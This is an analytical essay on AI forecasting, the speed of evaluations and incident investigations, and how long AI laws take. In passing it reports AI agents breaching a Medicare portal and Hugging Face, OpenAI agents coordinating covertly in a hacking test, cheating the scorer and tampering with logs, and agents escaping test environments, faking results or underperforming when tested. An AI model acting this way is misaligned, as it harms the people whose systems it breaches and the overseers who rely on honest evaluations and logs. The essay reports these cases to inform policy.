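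Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host, now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that models are limited in their usefulness because they can't learn as people do. He still thinks so, which makes his forecast more interesting than one from someone who was always optimistic about AI.

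Patel also brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Their forecasts appear below with those of Mowshowitz, who thinks the AI Futures Project's dates are slightly too early.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in November 2026 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Development doesn't slow |
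| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | No substantial slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No collective slowdown |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | None stated |
| Erdil | AI beyond any human expert through an intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | None stated |

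Patel summarises Erdil's first estimate as around a 20% chance before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the same event above 50%, and most of the difference comes from their disagreement over one question about recursive self-improvement.

Kokotajlo expects that progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI systems do all the research. He expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil points out that the automated researchers would have a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data. To make ten years of progress in six months, they would have to keep finding ways to use those resources more efficiently, for a total gain of many orders of magnitude, before the process stalled. He thinks there is too little evidence to expect that. The two therefore disagree about whether the ratio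 *b* will be below 1 and stay there long enough.

Erdil doesn't think AI is about to stall. He predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### The case for a slow arrival and a slow spread

If Erdil is right about the feedback loop, AI will keep improving roughly as fast as companies can add chips and collect data. Automated researchers would help, but scarce chips and slow feedback from experiments would hold them back. A date around 2040 is reasonable on these assumptions, even for someone who doesn't doubt the progress so far.

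Everyday experience of AI at work also gives the sceptics some support. One reader told Patel that they used AI all day in a real job and saw nothing like the progress he described. Patel agrees that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Employees improve over months by learning from mistakes and picking up how the organisation works, which current models do poorly. If that ability needs a new idea rather than more of the same training, trends in test scores can't be used to predict how long it will take.

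Even very capable AI might change the economy slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A hospital, for example, can't adopt a system until somebody has established that it is safe. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

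The economic evidence so far fits this account. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters expected. In LEAP's tenth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts forecast economic growth assuming AI capabilities advanced rapidly by 2030. The median expert expected advanced economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. These experts evidently think something other than AI's abilities will limit growth.

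In one of their more specific predictions, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. The prediction could still hold if AI merely matches people, but it now looks less secure.

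Slow adoption of AI gives extra years to people writing rules for its use in hospitals, but almost no extra time to people trying to align an automated AI researcher. The company that builds that system will be the first to use it, and can do so without any outside customers. Slow adoption would delay the automated researcher only indirectly, for instance if disappointing revenue left AI companies unable to pay for more chips.

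### Who has been right so far

Todd checked forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself against about 18 months of progress. Nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
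| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

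The worst miss was in mathematics. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

LEAP's coding forecasts went out of date almost as fast. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score expected by the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed. The question set had only 15 problems, so that score means five correct answers.

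Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks the loudest public predictions, is much harsher. It had settled five predictions by September 2026 and judged four wrong, including ones by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The two assessments are compatible because the site picks out bold claims and counts a prediction as wrong if it comes true a year late, while Todd considers how late it was. Lateness is the more useful measure for planning, although five cases are too few to prove much.

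A good general forecasting record hasn't been much of an advantage either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks, with 169 participants. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well.

*AI 2027* is unusual among aggressive forecasts because it made enough dated predictions for someone to grade. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The individual results were mixed:

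- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

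The overall grade rises from about 65% to 75% if each prediction, rather than each category, gets equal weight. The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published the full list so that others could check their work. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues had raised the grade to between 70% and 90%.

Dividing a forecast's timeline by a grade like this gives a revised date. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and predicted superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, it would take 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 70% to 90%, it would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the pace may change. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow, which moved their February estimate about a year later. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues found that, on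 METR's figures, AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

### What past scores reveal about future dates

Most of the misses have the same cause. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would continue on the faster trend that had started in 2024 or return to the older one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, and AI stayed on the faster one. That raised scores in mathematics and coding and lengthened time horizons, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than to five independent ones. If the trend slowed, the same forecasters could be too optimistic about everything at once.

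The scores also cover only intermediate steps, because no forecast of superintelligence has yet been marked right or wrong. Forecasters expected AI test scores to rise far more slowly than they did, but were roughly right that the economy would carry on much as before. Their record therefore supports moving forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, but not forecasts of its economic effects. Forecasting skill may also not transfer to stranger questions. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may do worse on conditional ones, such as how one event would change the chance of another. The same may be true of people, and almost every forecast of superintelligence is conditional on companies not slowing down.

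Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so a reader who adjusts for their past errors can easily correct the same error twice. Todd had fixed the main faults in his method by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to November 2027 in the first eight months of 2026. Moving it earlier again because his past forecasts were too slow would count the same evidence twice. A median that can move by two years in eight months is also not accurate to within a few months, whatever the forecaster's record.

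### Pooling the forecasts

A planner can combine these views in four steps: match the definitions, match the conditions, correct for known bias, and keep the spread.

Forecasts need a shared definition to be comparable, and the one used here is Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Christiano and Patel forecast superintelligence, which comes later, so their dates for this target would be somewhat earlier. Erdil's and LEAP's dates are also later than they would be for this target, because Erdil's full automation may include physical work and LEAP's AGI requires a panel's agreement.

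To be comparable, the forecasts need to share the same condition, which here is that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz already assume this. LEAP's panellists were free to allow for laws and pauses, which is another reason to expect that their date would be earlier than 2050 if they assumed no deliberate slowdown.

In April 2026, LEAP's experts expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year (1.2 doublings). In October, Todd thought that six hours was on track (two doublings). On his estimate, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as the experts expected. Their misses in mathematics would justify a much larger correction, and the uneventful economy would justify a smaller one. Halving the panel's remaining wait to correct for this bias is defensible, but only as a round figure. The AI Futures Project's November dates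 already reflect the recent surprises, so they don't need this correction.

It is better to keep several scenarios, each with a median time to superintelligence measured from December 2026, than to average the forecasts into one date. Averaging would hide the disagreement that matters most for planning.

The fast scenario has a median of 1.25 years, or March 2028, which falls between estimates based on two expert forecasts. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028, which is consistent with a median of roughly 1.1 years. If Christiano's one-in-three chance stayed the same every year, his median for superintelligence would be ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 years.

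The middle scenario has a median of 3.5 years, or mid-2030. Patel's "by 2030" means three or four years, depending on whether it includes 2030 itself. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a later median of 2033 in February 2026, but 80,000 Hours points out that the forecasters' definition of AGI also includes robotic skills, which are less advanced than the other skills it covers.

The slow scenario has a median of 13 years, or the end of 2039, which is close to Erdil's 2040. Halving the wait until LEAP's 2050 gives about 12 years, and halving the wait until 2057, the date adjusted for the possibility that AGI never arrives, gives about 15.

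All three scenarios are illustrations that no forecaster proposed, and someone who weighed the same evidence differently could easily choose other numbers. The simplest way to turn a median *m* into probabilities is to assume that the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

| Scenario | By December 2027 | By December 2028 | By December 2031 | By December 2036 |
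|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (median 1.25 years) | 43% | 67% | 94% | Over 99% |
| Middle (median 3.5 years) | 18% | 33% | 63% | 86% |
| Slow (median 13 years) | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Equal mixture of the three | 22% | 37% | 60% | 76% |

Assuming a constant yearly chance is crude, since it makes AI as likely to arrive next month as in any later month, if it hasn't arrived before then. But the results are not far from the forecasters' estimates. The slow scenario gives a 15% chance within three years, which is in the middle of Erdil's range for an intelligence explosion.

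The equal weights are also arbitrary, and a planner who finds Erdil's argument more convincing than Kokotajlo's should give it more weight. Averaging the three medians would give late 2032, which is years from any of them. The mixture reaches 50% in spring 2030, but it leaves a 22% chance of arrival within a year and a 24% chance of arrival more than ten years from now.

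## How long it takes to gather evidence

In the fast scenario, superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within 15 months. METR needed five or six months for each round of its trials of AI's effect on programming, not counting the time to design them or to persuade anyone to act on the results. An official who waits for a good trial before drafting a law could therefore use up a third or more of those 15 months.

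### The stages of a study

Researchers first need access to an AI system or to the company that makes it. They then design the study, collect and analyse data, and publish. Somebody with authority then has to accept the result. Few studies record how long each stage took, but the dates of recent projects give a rough idea.

Access depends on the company's consent, which often comes with conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied two versions of the model, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Because some of this was sensitive, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text before publication. Standing arrangements could save time. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each AI company periodically, so the two sides shouldn't have to negotiate from scratch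 each time.

Designing a study is quick when researchers can reuse an old test. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon within about a month because the tasks already existed. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay a measurement or rule it out. A new design takes much longer. METR decided in February to change its productivity experiment and published the first results from a replacement nine months later.

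| Type of evidence | Example | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 | About a month from the model's release, with existing tasks |
| Incident investigation | METR's inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents | Six days on site, with publication about six weeks after the incident |
| Embedded assessment | METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of work and one week to publish |
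| Randomised trial | METR's first study of experienced programmers | About five months from the first tasks to publication |

The time others take to respond to published evidence varies most. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. But Anthropic concluded in a February risk report that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and METR's review of that report came out only in May. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the original evidence. It agreed partly because the model had by then been in use for months and nobody had publicly reported it automating research in a key field. That kind of evidence only accumulates with time, and by May Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

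### Three rounds of productivity studies

METR's work on programmers shows how studies fall behind the systems they measure. In the first trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, some with AI and some without.

| Study | AI that participants used | Published | Newer AI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | Claude 4, released in May |
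| Second trial, from August 2025 | The tools available as the trial went on | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, released that month |
| Fixed task | Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 | 30 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November |

All three times, at least one newer model was available by the time METR published. People nevertheless often cited the first result, a 19% slowdown, as evidence that AI doesn't help good programmers.

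The best argument for slow studies is that a survey done in an afternoon can get the direction of an effect wrong. The developers in the first trial expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, when it had in fact slowed them down.

The second trial had problems that the first had mostly avoided. Besides the developers who refused to work without AI, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a difficulty in measuring how long tasks take, because many people now run several AI agents at once. If a programmer supervises three agents for three hours and finishes three tasks, each task takes three hours from start to finish but only about an hour of the programmer's attention. A trial that times tasks separately can miss most of the gain from running agents in parallel.

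METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems. All participants used AI, so nobody had to give it up, and METR counted only active human time. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up.

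That figure compares two models on one task. It doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI, and a fixed task leaves out the choice of what to work on. METR also published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main posts. Accepting less review to publish sooner is probably sensible for a fast-moving subject, as long as readers treat the number as provisional.

Evidence from old models can still be useful. If one model can do a task, its successors usually can too, so a demonstration of ability remains informative after the model is replaced. But a finding that AI *cannot* do something may no longer hold after the next release. Reassuring evidence therefore goes out of date sooner, which is a problem for anyone who wants proof of danger before acting.

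METR handles this by making some of its judgements about the future. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, it also assessed the risk from the next six months of development, provided that the trend didn't break. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within a month, and the judgement still applied. But trends do break. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her mid-January forecast that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March she thought this was much too conservative.

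### Why better models take longer to measure

Cotra changed her mind because METR estimated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 succeeded at so many of the tasks that METR had few left for estimating the task length at which its success rate fell to half.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks on 29 January, and five weeks later the set was already close to its limit. METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

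METR published its next major update on 20 November, more than eight months after the tests had nearly run out. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people much longer, and open-ended work that calls for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

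Models did much worse on tasks where answers could not be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two tests of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

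Models improved even at designing evaluations. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But staff members may disagree about whether the same work is borderline or below the bar, and it is hard to extend a trend from grades like these. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

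Others find the same gap. OpenAI reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Forecasters most need results on this kind of work, but experts have to read and grade each piece.

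Harder tests are slow to build because people have to do the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the $100,000 cost of a set of hard science questions shocked academics in 2024. Timing three people on each of 50 eight-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours of skilled work. If each task took a 40-hour week, the total would be 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

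Hiring more people at once gets around some of the delay, but nobody can finish a year-long task in less than a year. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by this factor while people complete a task that takes *T* months:

growth = 2^(*T* ÷ 3.6)

For a month-long task the factor is a tolerable 1.2. For a year-long task it is about 10, so models would have far surpassed the test before anyone knew how long it takes a human. Evaluators can start timing people early or guess how long they would take, but guesses make the result less certain.

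Models also make measurement harder by cheating. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. If a model fools the automatic scorer, an evaluator must read the attempts and decide whether to count them as failures, discard them or run them again. METR now also studies whether models could underperform on purpose or tamper with tests, since a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

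The trend has held up despite these problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift a projected date by only about four months (3.6 × log₂ 2.3). The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

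New tests can also become saturated. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes in 2028. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test.

### Learning about incidents

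Accidents show what AI systems do in real conditions, which no laboratory test can, but outsiders can learn from an accident only once they hear about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't find out until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

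A delay of about three months is most of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can do to double. During the delay, Australian officials couldn't look for similar breaches or use the case to argue for new rules. The remedy depends on what caused the delay. A legal reporting deadline helps if a company knows about a breach and keeps quiet, but does little if the company hasn't noticed what its agent did.

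Disclosure was much faster when the victim detected the attack. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, found intruders in its systems in July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the attack late in the week before 20 July and said an autonomous AI agent system had run it from start to finish.

It took longer to learn why it had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found at OpenAI. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days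 trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

Three people did the investigation. According to the report's opening statement, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), they spent six days in total at OpenAI, and OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those noted in the text. The incident, as OpenAI defined it, ran from 7 to 13 July, and the findings were public by 27 August. Most of the six weeks in between presumably went on arranging access, analysing logs, writing and review.

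It took six days to establish much of what the agents did, but finding out what in their training led them to do it takes longer. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These researchers would need access to the training data and the ability to run the models involved. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. If companies agreed to this access before the next incident, investigators could start while the logs and models were still available.

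In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. A warning helps only if someone can act on it before the next generation of agents arrives.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that act on weak evidence can lock in rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for stronger evidence can leave society exposed to a danger that grows quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the *evidence dilemma*. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer by the report's authors, explains why a yearly publication can't keep up.

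Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring a high standard of proof delays regulation. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to put off regulation, and AI companies have a similar interest in delay and control much of the evidence. Harms that are easy to measure or have happened before are the easiest to document, so policymakers who demand proof tend to neglect unprecedented ones. Casper et al. propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to keep records, report incidents and let outsiders study their systems.

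There are also serious reasons to wait. A mistaken rule costs money, and it can outlast the reason for it because officials and companies have adapted to it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Negotiators agreed on this threshold in 2023, and it doesn't count the computation done when a model is used, which reasoning models have since made far more important. The European Commission can change the threshold, which limits the damage, but a treaty between rival countries would be much harder to correct. A failed rule may also use up the support that a better one would need.

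Some arithmetic makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that acting now, instead of after a study, costs *C*. If the danger is real and the rule works, acting now avoids a loss of *D*. With a probability *p* that the danger is real and *q* that the rule works, acting now is better when:

*p* × *q* × *D* > *C*

If the avoidable loss is ten times a rule's cost and the rule would certainly work, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify it. If the rule has only a one-in-four chance of working, the danger must be at least 40% likely. So people who agree about the risk can still disagree about acting now because they have different opinions of the proposed rule. Rules that only produce evidence are relatively easy to justify, since they cost little and improve later decisions.

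For the most important questions, strong evidence might not arrive in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October 2026 essay in *TIME*, Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a research organisation. His estimate reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain open until it is too late to change course, and he doesn't claim that it is precise. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and that AI development should be paused now.

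According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the essay lists four skills an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Irving considers these close to what companies already train for. OpenAI's agents showed some hacking and coordination in July, but that is far from evidence that they could defeat humanity or would try to.

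In a longer interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving says that companies' plans for alignment might work, but that he sees no compelling evidence they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Experiments on today's models can make success more or less plausible, but a direct test would require a superhuman system, and if the method failed, the people running the test might not get another chance. Theory could provide some of the missing evidence, which is one reason Irving wants a broader range of research during a slowdown.

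Irving is right that a government shouldn't wait for this question to be settled, but some evidence could still arrive in time. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were enough to change several forecasts. Evidence about whether inspectors can detect a violation, or whether a pause would simply move training elsewhere, could also come soon enough. That evidence is relevant to *q*, which Irving's 50% doesn't cover.

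### Thresholds agreed in advance

Much of the delay after a study comes from arguments about how bad a result has to be before anyone acts. A company or government can settle this beforehand by choosing what to measure, what level should trigger action, and what the response will be. When the results come in, the only remaining question is whether the measurement has really reached that level.

The burden of proof can also be on showing that a model is safe. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released some of their models with extra protections against biological or other weapons of mass destruction. They couldn't prove that the models were dangerous, but they couldn't rule it out either. Under this kind of threshold, weak evidence is a reason for caution, and a company has to do more research before it can relax the protections.

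Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a harder test. As Cotra describes it, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

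In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and the next day Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

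Anthropic took five days to go from an outside finding to a formal statement, which is very fast. This was possible partly because the rule used the word "expect", so expected progress counted as well as observed progress. The size and cause of the acceleration were still in dispute, and under a rule that required observed progress, Anthropic could have waited several more quarters for a clearer answer.

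The word "expect" leaves a lot to the company's discretion. Anthropic's private central estimate in August was already just below two, and its models were improving. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected progress to pass two soon, so on a plain reading the company could have declared the threshold met then, but it didn't do so until November. It is harder for outsiders to check when a company began to expect something than to ask to see a measurement.

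A better threshold would assign the decision to an assessor with access to the data and no stake in the answer, and set a deadline. It would also specify what happens if the assessor can't tell whether the threshold has been crossed. A company gains by withholding evidence or making it hard to interpret if the default is to continue, but has a reason to help the assessor finish quickly if the default is to slow down.

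## How long laws and treaties take

To respond to METR's November findings as quickly as Anthropic did, a government would have needed a suitable law already in force. Recent AI laws take from about eight months to more than seven years to go from first text to binding duties.

### From first text to binding duty

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. The US state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds independent audits. None of these laws limits how capable a model a company may train.

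Times in the table start on the day the AI rules first appeared in a bill. The approval date is the day of the last vote or signature the law needed, and the binding date is the day companies have to comply with its duties.

| Law | First text | Approved | Duties bind | Days to approval | Days from approval to duties | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 21 Apr 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 1,126 | 438 | 1,564 |
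| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | 21 Apr 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 Dec 2027 | 1,126 | 1,290 | 2,416 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems inside products | 21 Apr 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 Aug 2028 | 1,126 | 1,534 | 2,660 |
| California SB 1047 | 7 Feb 2024 | Vetoed 29 Sep 2024 | Never | 235 (to veto) | – | – |
| California SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 265 | 94 | 359 |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 Mar 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | 289 | 378 | 667 |
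| Illinois SB 315: incident reports | 11 May 2026 | 6 Jul 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 56 | 179 | 235 |
| Illinois SB 315: safety plans and audits | 11 May 2026 | 6 Jul 2026 | 1 Jan 2028 | 56 | 544 | 600 |

The official action histories in LegiScan's *CA SB53* and *IL SB0315* give the California and Illinois votes. For New York, BillTrack50's *NY S06953* gives the dates of passage and signature, and the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the date of the bill's first version.

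The Illinois legislature passed its AI safety bill, SB 315, quickly. A senator filed it in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans, but Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* explains that an amendment replaced the whole text in May 2026. Both houses passed the new version within 18 days of the amendment's filing, with no votes against it in the House. They had a reason to hurry, since an Illinois bill that passes after 31 May normally can't take effect until June of the following year.

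The 18 days leave out most of the drafting, because California and New York had already worked out what a "frontier developer" is and what it should have to report. California's drafting took much longer than the table shows. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes SB 53 as a pared-back successor to SB 1047 that builds on an expert report from June 2025. Governor Newsom had asked for expert advice when he vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53's sponsor added the main transparency rules in July, after the report. Counting from the first text of SB 1047, California took 694 days, nearly twice the figure for SB 53 alone.

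When a law takes years to negotiate, the technology may change so much that the law has to cover something new. This happened during the EU's 37 months of negotiation over the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each had to agree on a position before they could bargain with each other. ChatGPT came out 19 months into this process. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so the negotiators had to write them when the rest of the law was already well advanced.

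New York's legislature took 99 days to pass the RAISE Act, and the governor took another 190 to sign it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an unusual custom in which the governor demands changes to a passed bill, signs it, and relies on the legislature to make the changes in a second bill. Governor Hochul has done this with about one in seven bills. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the second RAISE bill on 27 March 2026, which brought the law closer to California's.

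Most of these laws give companies a long time to prepare after approval. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires safety plans and yearly audits from January 2028, and the state's first report on what it has learned is due by January 2029. The wait for the audits is nearly ten times as long as the 56 days between the bill's first text and the governor's signature. The earliest median forecast that Lifland and colleagues gave in August for the Automated Coder falls two months before the first of these audits.

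This is probably the easiest delay to shorten, because a legislature can do it by changing a date. Companies need some time to prepare, and Illinois needs auditors who understand frontier models, which few do. But developers already publish safety plans under California's law, so it is hard to see why the publishing requirement has to wait until 2028.

Legislators can also delay a law's requirements after passing it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the EU's AI Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the old rules would have applied. The EU institutions took 37 months to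 approve the original Act and about eight to amend it.

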